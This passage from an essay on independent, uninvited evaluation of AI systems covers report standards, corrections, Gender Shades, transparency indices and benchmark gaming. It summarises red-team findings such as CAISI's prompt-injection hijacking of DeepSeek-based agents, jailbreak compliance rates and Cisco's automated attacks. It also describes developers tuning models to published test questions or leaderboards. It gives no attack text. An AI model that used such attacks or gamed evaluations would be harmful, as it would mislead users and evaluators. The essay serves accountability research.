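5. The body publishes a short statement of what it confirmed and what it could not check.

The hash shows that nobody has altered the file since publication, but not that the transcripts are genuine. Rerunning the prompts helps to check whether they are, as does asking the developer to find the conversations in its logs. For less dangerous material, a simpler arrangement is enough, such as NewsGuard's practice of giving prompts to researchers who ask to verify its work.

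Sexual images of children are an exception, because even sending them as evidence can be a crime. FLARE-AI asks about such material at the start and directs the reporter to the appropriate authorities instead of accepting it.

### What the published report should contain

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard list of what readers need to know about an evaluation. It has six headings, and under each the evaluator should justify their choices, state their assumptions and admit the limits. The table adapts the list to a test the developer didn't invite.

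| Heading | What to include |
|---|---|
| Who did the test | Relevant expertise, and any history with the companies tested |
| What they tested | Product, version, dates and the exact claim, plus the changes that would make the result out of date |
| How they tested it | Questions, marking rules, number of attempts and anything left out |
| Access and resources | Route to the system, type of account, budget, and what the evaluator couldn't see |
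| Integrity | Who paid, why the evaluator chose these companies, and any ties to them or their rivals |
| Review and communication | Who checked the work, what the developer replied, and where to report a mistake |

Evaluators neglect the integrity heading most. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on leading AI systems, some by developers and some by outsiders, from 0 to 2 under each heading. The average was 1.25 for describing what was tested but 0.15 for integrity, on which 17 of the 20 reports gave no information. The scores measure openness, not quality, so a report could get full marks for review by admitting that it had no outside review and explaining why.

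Uninvited evaluators have conflicts of interest too. At the end of its September 2025 announcement, NewsGuard describes its business and says its data help to "provide guardrails for generative AI models", so the companies it grades are also potential customers. It would be more useful to list which of the ten companies were paying NewsGuard next to the scores, even if none were. A tester who receives free credits from one developer, or consults for its rival, should also disclose that next to the scores.

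### Answering objections and making corrections

Developers tend to raise the same few objections, and each calls for different evidence.

| Objection | What would settle it | What the evaluator owes if the developer is right |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong product | A record of the route for each answer, and the same questions put to both products on the same days | A correction wherever the finding names the wrong product |
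| Old version | The dates on which the developer offered that version, and to whom | A correction if the report called the version current; otherwise nothing |
| Unrealistic prompts | Results for each type of prompt, and data on how often people use each type | A new overall rate, if the report gave one |
| Already fixed | A new run of the whole test, including questions the developer hasn't seen | A dated update; the original finding stands |

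Developers' objections that a test used old models are often only partly right. Google told Full Fact that its tests had used out-of-date Gemini models. Two of the three came from an older generation, but the third, Gemini 3.1 Pro, belonged to what Full Fact called Google's most recent one. Gemini 3.1 Pro was wrong on seven of the 33 items on Full Fact's list of errors from before its articles appeared. The age of the other models can't explain those seven errors, although testing through an API might. Google also told AFP that CCDH had tested "an older model that no longer powers Gemini". If that model powered Gemini on the day of the test, CCDH has nothing to correct.

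When critics called its prompts misleading, NewsGuard replied that real users include people with false beliefs and people who want to spread lies. Blachez and colleagues give separate results for each type of prompt, which lets readers decide how much weight each type deserves.

Checking a claim that a fault is fixed requires a full retest because an update can improve some answers and worsen others. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Online Harms AI Audit* found that one Gemini update left the overall failure rate roughly unchanged, while failure rates rose for some harms and fell for others. A developer that retested only the harms with lower failure rates could have honestly reported success.

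When someone repeats NewsGuard's tests and gets different results, NewsGuard points out that answers change as reliable articles appear and companies update their models. An evaluator could use that explanation to excuse almost any mistake, so anyone who relies on it should be able to show the original answers and their dates.

The evaluator should publish a correction if a statement was untrue when published, whoever finds the mistake. If the statement was true but the system has since changed, a dated update is enough. If the developer accepts the facts but disagrees about what they mean, the evaluator should publish the developer's reply. The headline finding of Stanford's first test of legal research tools, for instance, needed to name the product more clearly, but the results for the tool actually tested did not need to change.

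A correction should appear at the top of the original report and give the old figure, the new one and the effect on the conclusion. The evaluator should also send it to the developer and to any news organisation that covered the finding. Even the two reversed percentages in NewsGuard's test of voice assistants warrant a correction, because they determine whether readers blame OpenAI or Google for the worse result.

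## Whether unsolicited evaluation improves or distorts accountability

A tester can publish an accurate study and promptly correct any mistakes, yet leave the developer's conduct unchanged or make it worse. Supporters and skeptics of uninvited testing disagree mostly about what happens after publication.

Defenders of unsolicited evaluation argue that a company gains little by announcing a fault its customers haven't noticed, so someone else has to find and publicize it. Customers can then switch, rivals can advertise a better score, and the company has a reason to fix the fault sooner. Regulators get evidence that no developer paid for or approved. Buyers can check advertising claims, as lawyers could when Stanford researchers tested products sold as free of hallucinations. A developer can't prevent any of this by declining to take part, and uninvited testers can keep working without its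 goodwill, which invited testers often need.

Critics answer that sound tests can still have bad effects. A newspaper or campaign group usually gets attention only if it finds a shocking answer, so the public hears mostly about failures. Testers also favour systems that are easy to access, so a company with a public API or published weights gets more scrutiny than one that keeps its system private, even if the private system is more dangerous. The scrutinised company then fixes whatever the testers measured, because testers will measure it again. If its safety staff were working on a serious fault that no outsider had seen, a minor but embarrassing finding could pull them away from it and leave users worse off.

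If the defenders of unsolicited evaluation are right, companies should improve more after an outside test than they would have otherwise, and the improvement should extend beyond the questions in the test. The classic evidence concerns facial analysis software.

### What changed after Gender Shades

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese service Face++ that classified faces as male or female. They collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and a dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type. They ran the photographs through the companies' public services in April and May 2017. In December they sent the companies the paper with the names removed, and in February 2018 they published it with the names. IBM released a new version 66 days after receiving the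 paper, and Microsoft and Face++ took a little over six months.

For *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the *Gender Shades* test on 21 August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos. They chose Amazon because it was promoting its Rekognition software to police, and Kairos because it had publicly engaged with the first study. The 2017 figures below come from *Gender Shades* and the 2018 figures from the follow-up.

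| Company | Named in first study | All faces, 2017 | All faces, 2018 | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.3% | 0.5% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 10.0% | 1.6% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 8.7% | Not measured | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 6.6% | Not measured | 22.5% |

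All three companies in the first study made far fewer errors in 2018, and they improved most for darker-skinned women, the group for whom they had been least accurate. Chance can't explain the contrast with Amazon, whose error rate for the roughly 270 darker-skinned women in the test has a 95% interval of about 26% to 37%. Random guessing would be wrong only half the time. All five programs were still least accurate for darker-skinned women.

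Microsoft and IBM both referred to Gender Shades when they announced their new versions. Ruchir Puri, the chief scientist of IBM Research, described "a very fruitful relationship" with Buolamwini (O'Brien, 2019, *Face recognition researcher fights Amazon over biased AI*). Buolamwini also presented the study's findings to a committee of the US House of Representatives and asked Congress to halt police adoption of face recognition until it had set rules (Buolamwini, 2019, *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*).

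In June 2020 IBM left the face recognition market, and Amazon and Microsoft said they would stop selling the technology to police, at least for a time. Those decisions came during nationwide protests over police violence, so the audit was at most one of several causes.

In response to the audit, IBM built a database of a million faces from photographs posted on Flickr, to help researchers measure and reduce bias. The people pictured had not agreed to appear in a face recognition dataset. A company can therefore score better on an accuracy test by treating people badly in a way the test doesn't measure.

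### Amazon's objections

Amazon criticized the follow-up within days. In *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, Matt Wood, who ran AI at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, objected that the researchers had tested the wrong feature, ignored the recommended settings and used an old version of Rekognition.

The objection that the study tested the wrong feature was partly right. Facial analysis guesses attributes such as gender, whereas facial recognition matches a face to a specific person. Police mainly wanted recognition, but Raji and Buolamwini had tested analysis. ITIF's *Note to Press* (2019), from a Washington technology think tank, complained that *The New York Times* and others had treated the two as the same. A group of AI researchers, including Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, defended the study in an open letter. According to Biometric Update's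 *Group of researchers calls for Amazon to stop selling biometric Rekognition*, they argued that bias in one feature was a reason to worry about the other.

Later US government trials found large racial differences in the error rates of facial recognition software. Those results support the researchers' suspicion about the industry, but they don't establish an error rate for Amazon's matching feature. Wood acknowledged that nobody could download Rekognition to test it outside Amazon's cloud. Researchers who wanted to test it without Amazon's help had to use the public service, as Raji and Buolamwini did.

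Wood's second objection concerned confidence scores, which estimate how likely each of the program's answers is to be correct. Amazon recommended that police ignore any match below 99%. The researchers had accepted the program's likelier answer whatever its score, a choice that can greatly affect the measured error rate. IBM reran the test on its own new version, counting only answers above 99% confidence, and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, where Raji and Buolamwini had found 17.0%.

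A high confidence threshold can hide a disparity as well as reduce it. In the 2017 test, IBM's confidence scores were close to the maximum for lighter-skinned people and much more spread out for darker-skinned women. A threshold of 99% would therefore discard a larger share of the darker-skinned women's results, and a low error rate among the rest would not show how often the program had failed to give a usable answer. A tester should report both the errors above the threshold and the share of each group that falls below it.

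Customers may not use the recommended threshold anyway. An Oregon sheriff's office that used Rekognition said, "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold," according to Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*. The office later explained that it used matches only as leads and left decisions to officers.

Wood was also correct that the tested version was out of date. Amazon updated Rekognition in November 2018, after the August test but before the January publication. Buolamwini replied that some customers keep using old versions and asked how many had switched. As with GAO's tests of chatbots, the results applied only to the version tested.

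Amazon said it had run the new version on more than 12,000 images of men and women from six ethnic groups and found no significant difference in accuracy. Wood gave no error rates for the groups, and ethnicity is a poor substitute for skin type because people of the same ethnicity can have very different skin types. Wood also said that Amazon had been unable to reproduce the study and that the researchers had not taken up its offers to work together. The letter's signatories answered that the photographs were available under licence, and that IBM and Microsoft, which could not accept the licence, had got comparable results by following the instructions in the paper.

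According to Computerworld's *Google, Facebook, Microsoft AI experts slam Amazon's Rekognition*, the signatories included staff at Google, Facebook and Microsoft, which competed with Amazon. This competition is a reason to check their arguments, though their point about the sheriff's office didn't depend on who made it.

### How much of the improvement the audit caused

It is tempting to treat Amazon and Kairos as a control group, which would show how companies behave when nobody tests them. That would require measurements of both groups before and after the audit. The effect of naming a company would then be:

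effect = (N₁ − N₂) − (U₁ − U₂)

Between 2017 and August 2018, the named companies' average error rate for darker-skinned women fell 22.5 points, from 30.0% to 7.5%. The unnamed companies averaged 26.9% in August 2018, but nobody had measured them in 2017, so their change over the same period is unknown.

If the unnamed companies' error rate had also been 26.9% in 2017, they hadn't improved, and the estimated effect of naming would be the full 22.5 points. If they had started at 38%, they had improved by about 11 points without being named, and the estimate would be about half as large. The estimate would be zero if they had started at about 49%, which is close to random guessing. Commercial products were probably not that bad, so industry-wide improvement is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

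It is also hard to tell how much the first study caused companies to improve. Buolamwini and Gebru picked large companies with an established business in this technology, which may have been readier than others to improve. IBM released its new version so soon that its engineers may have started work on it before they saw the paper. Kairos had read the first study and responded to it, so it was affected too. The American Civil Liberties Union had separately tested Amazon's Rekognition in the summer of 2018, and Buolamwini had emailed Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos. Amazon's November update could have been a response to either or neither.

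The announcements that referred to Gender Shades are better evidence that the audit led to the fixes than the comparison is, even though companies like to appear responsive. The audit probably made Microsoft and IBM fix the problem sooner, but nobody can say how much sooner.

### How taking part changes a company's score

Companies can also improve a score by helping its evaluators, without changing how they behave. The Foundation Model Transparency Index illustrates this because its method has moved between uninvited and cooperative scoring. Its researchers score companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their models, such as the computing power used in training. They grade documents instead of testing systems, but an evaluator of a chatbot faces the same problem whenever a developer's help changes the result.

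| Edition | Companies | Source of information | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Public information, which companies could then dispute | 37 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Reports that the companies submitted | 58 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Reports from seven companies, the researchers' own searches for six | 41 |

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) reports that companies disclosed new facts on an average of 16.6 indicators in the second edition, which raised the average score by 14.2 points. Without those disclosures the average would have been about 44, so they account for roughly two-thirds of the 21-point rise from the first edition, though the two editions covered different companies. Several companies gained credit simply by stating that they did not use human labour to create training data, which they may never have had a reason to announce.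 A low score based on public information can therefore mean either that a company is hiding something or that nobody had asked for the information.

The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) changed many of the indicators and added companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI. But some of the decline was real. AI21 Labs, for instance, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but did not do so for its 2025 model.

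The seven companies that submitted reports in 2025 averaged 54, and the six that didn't averaged 25. Part of that gap must come from the reports, but companies with more to show are also more likely to submit one. Anthropic didn't submit a report and scored 46, higher than Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta, which all did. An evaluator who accepts help from some companies should publish two scores for each of them, one based only on public evidence and one that includes the extra information. Readers could then compare all the companies on the first score and still see what the cooperative ones added.

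All five Frontier Model Forum members in the index's 2025 edition ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but have little reason to be highly transparent. If they are right, public comparisons can keep companies from ranking at the bottom without making any of them highly transparent.

### The US government's tests of DeepSeek

An evaluator can be independent of the developer, in Adan and colleagues' sense, and still want a particular result, for example because it belongs to a government competing with the developer's country.

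In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI plan called for the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to examine Chinese models for censorship and alignment with Communist Party positions. At the end of September, CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models: R1, its later version R1-0528, and V3.1. It compared them with three OpenAI models and one Anthropic model on 19 benchmarks, some public and some private. CAISI ran DeepSeek's published weights on servers it controlled, so DeepSeek couldn't watch or interfere.

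CAISI reported that the best American model outperformed DeepSeek's V3.1 on almost every test, with the largest gaps in software engineering and cybersecurity. When CAISI tried to hijack agents by prompt injection, those built on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow the malicious instructions. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did.

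Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the results showed that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". Critics saw the study as trade policy presented as safety research. Eric Hartford, who publishes modified versions of open models, objected that CAISI had found no hidden malicious code but had made ordinary weaknesses of open models look like a threat from China. CAISI had cooperation agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies that made all the American models in the comparison.

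Defenders can point out that a government has good reason to examine foreign software that its companies are downloading in large numbers. A business that builds an agent on R1-0528 needs to know that attackers can hijack it, whatever the politics of the agency that discovered this. Because DeepSeek had published the weights, anyone could repeat the tests that used public questions. The American models CAISI tested included gpt-oss, whose weights OpenAI publishes, so CAISI wasn't simply comparing open models with closed ones.

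The measurements seem more reliable than the conclusion Lutnick drew from them. In January 2025, researchers at Cisco, which sells security products, tried an automated attack on R1 with 50 harmful prompts, and all of them succeeded. The same attack succeeded 96% of the time against Llama 3.1 405B, from the American company Meta, and 26% of the time against OpenAI's o1-preview. Including Llama in CAISI's comparison would have made weak safeguards look much less like a Chinese problem. CAISI's results support a warning about particular DeepSeek models, but not a general claim about foreign AI, given the models it chose to compare.

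The figure for government narratives has a similar limit. A test that covers only Beijing's claims can show that a model repeats them, but ranking models by political bias would also require testing for misleading claims that Washington and other governments promote. An evaluator with a stake in the results can reduce such doubts by having outsiders choose the comparison models and questions before testing begins.

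### When developers test their rivals

Developers also test each other's models, and the public usually hears about it only when something goes wrong. In August 2025, *WIRED* reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. OpenAI had connected Claude to internal tools through the API and compared it with OpenAI's own models on coding, writing and safety, including prompts about self-harm. Anthropic said OpenAI's technical staff had also been using its coding tools, in breach of terms that forbid customers from building competing services. OpenAI replied that evaluating other companies' systems was standard in the industry. Anthropic said it would still give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

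Rivals are in some ways ideal testers because they have the money and expertise to find subtle faults and a strong motive to look. But OpenAI used its results from testing Claude to adjust its own models, so Claude's users learned nothing from them. If OpenAI had published only the tests that Claude failed, readers would have learned about real faults but still got a misleading comparison. Anthropic also had reason to worry about a competitor copying its model.

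Later that month, Anthropic and OpenAI published tests of each other's models that they had run by agreement. Anthropic reported that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as or better than its own models overall in simulated scenarios. That finding deserves more trust than one favouring Claude, because Anthropic had no commercial reason to invent it. When a company's test of a rival favours its own models, readers should wait for someone else to repeat the test before trusting the result.

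### Which systems attract the most tests

Critics are largely right that scrutiny is uneven. Buolamwini and Gebru did not test Google because it had no public gender classifier at the time. CAISI could examine DeepSeek's models so thoroughly because the company had published their weights. Outsiders could count the images that Grok posted on X, but not those it made privately in its app. In each case, the testers were right to use the access available, but readers could easily have assumed that whatever went untested was safer.

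Unsolicited evaluation could give developers a reason to restrict access. A company considering whether to publish its model's weights knows that critics will probably run thousands of tests on the model, while its rivals' private models will escape such testing. There is little evidence on how much this affects the decision, since companies also have commercial and security reasons to keep weights private. Testers can at least avoid rewarding secrecy by listing the systems they couldn't reach as "unknown" alongside the ones they tested. ITIF went further, suggesting that the government's standards institute extend its face recognition trials to cloud services.

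Even within a single study, some findings get more attention than others. Raji and Buolamwini's follow-up found that Microsoft had cut its error rate for darker-skinned women from 21% to under 2% in about a year. The *Times* headline that ITIF criticised was about Amazon. That was a fair choice for a newspaper, because police were using Amazon's product and Amazon's results were much worse. But if companies get little credit for fixing a fault, their main reason to fix the next one is fear of bad publicity.

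### How to detect a fix aimed only at the test

The most serious objection to outside testing is that companies learn to pass the test without fixing the underlying fault. An evaluator who holds back some questions to check a claimed fix can also use them to measure how much of the improvement is general.

In a hypothetical study, a tester writes 400 questions about voting rules and divides them at random into two sets of 200. A chatbot gets 30% of each set wrong. The tester publishes one set, keeps the other private, and retests the chatbot after the developer announces a fix.

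| Questions (hypothetical) | Errors before the fix | Errors after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 30% | 5% |
| Held back | 30% | 25% |

The developer has removed five-sixths of the errors on the published questions but only one-sixth on the others. Because the questions were split at random, fixing the general fault should have improved both sets about equally. About 20 of the 25 points gained on the published set therefore came from work that didn't carry over to other questions. With 200 questions in each set, the gap between error rates of 5% and 25% is far too large to be chance.

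An engineer who conscientiously corrects every reported error would also produce this pattern, so it doesn't prove bad faith. The corrections may also help many people, if the published questions are the ones voters ask most. If those questions made up 80% of real use, the error rate that users experience would fall from 30% to 9% (0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 25%). The developer could truthfully report a large benefit, but not that it had solved the general problem.

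A developer can find even the held-back questions in its logs, so the tester should keep the correct answers and marks private and write some new questions for the second round. If the developer still offers the old version through its API, the tester can compare both versions on the new questions. The tester can also reword the published questions. A chatbot that answers the original question correctly but the reworded one incorrectly has probably memorized the wording without learning the fact.

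Raji and Buolamwini couldn't completely rule out that the companies had tuned their programs to the test photographs. They had not shared the photographs with the companies before the second test, but the first paper gave enough detail for a company to assemble the same set from parliamentary websites. They acknowledged that the improved programs might do less well on other faces. A second collection, from the parliaments of six other countries, would have tested that.

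Companies sometimes tune their models for a particular test. Shivalika Singh and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta privately tried 27 versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks chatbots by visitors' votes, before it released Llama 4 in April 2025. An experimental version tuned for conversation reached second place, and the downloadable version ranked far lower. Chatbot Arena works with developers, so this wasn't an unsolicited evaluation, but a company has the same incentive whenever the public watches a score. Outsiders also can't easily check whether a model was trained on a test's questions. Wan and colleagues found that none of the 13 companies adequately disclosed the overlap between its training data and the tests it reported.

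### What recent research has measured

Very few studies from 2025 or 2026 measure whether outside evaluation changes what AI developers do. Most of the relevant work scores companies and then argues that scoring should help.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve developers on 65 criteria. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. A company that adopted the best practice among the twelve on each criterion would have scored 54%, so most could improve a great deal by copying their competitors. Stelling and colleagues argue that public scores may encourage such improvement by affecting a company's reputation with regulators and potential staff. They cite earlier research for that effect but did not test it.

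They also found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions of their policies without a clear explanation, even though other groups had been publicly scoring the same companies. Publicity alone may therefore not improve conduct, but scoring may still have helped, because the companies might have weakened their policies further without it.

The Transparency Index has the longest record of repeated scores, but it is no more conclusive. Companies disclosed more when the researchers asked them to in 2024, which is direct evidence that an outside evaluation can change what companies publish. By 2025, Meta's score had halved and Mistral's had fallen by more than two-thirds, although stricter indicators explain some of the decline. The index also has no comparison group of similar, unscored companies.

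A better study would be fairly cheap for a group that already tests chatbots every month. The group could test ten companies' chatbots for several months, then send its findings to five of the companies, chosen at random, and to the other five two months later. If the first five improved sooner, contact with the evaluator would be the likely reason. Every company would have a measurement from before the intervention, which Amazon and Kairos lacked. The delay would be acceptable only for minor faults, since evaluators should not withhold dangerous ones for an experiment.

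Ten companies are too few to detect a modest effect, so the group should also report a random half of the errors it finds at each company. If the ten chatbots made 30 errors each, the study could compare 150 reported errors with 150 unreported ones. A much higher repair rate among the reported errors would show that developers act on what outsiders tell them. If the group also tracked how quickly errors disappeared before it contacted the companies, it could tell whether reporting some errors leads developers to fix others.
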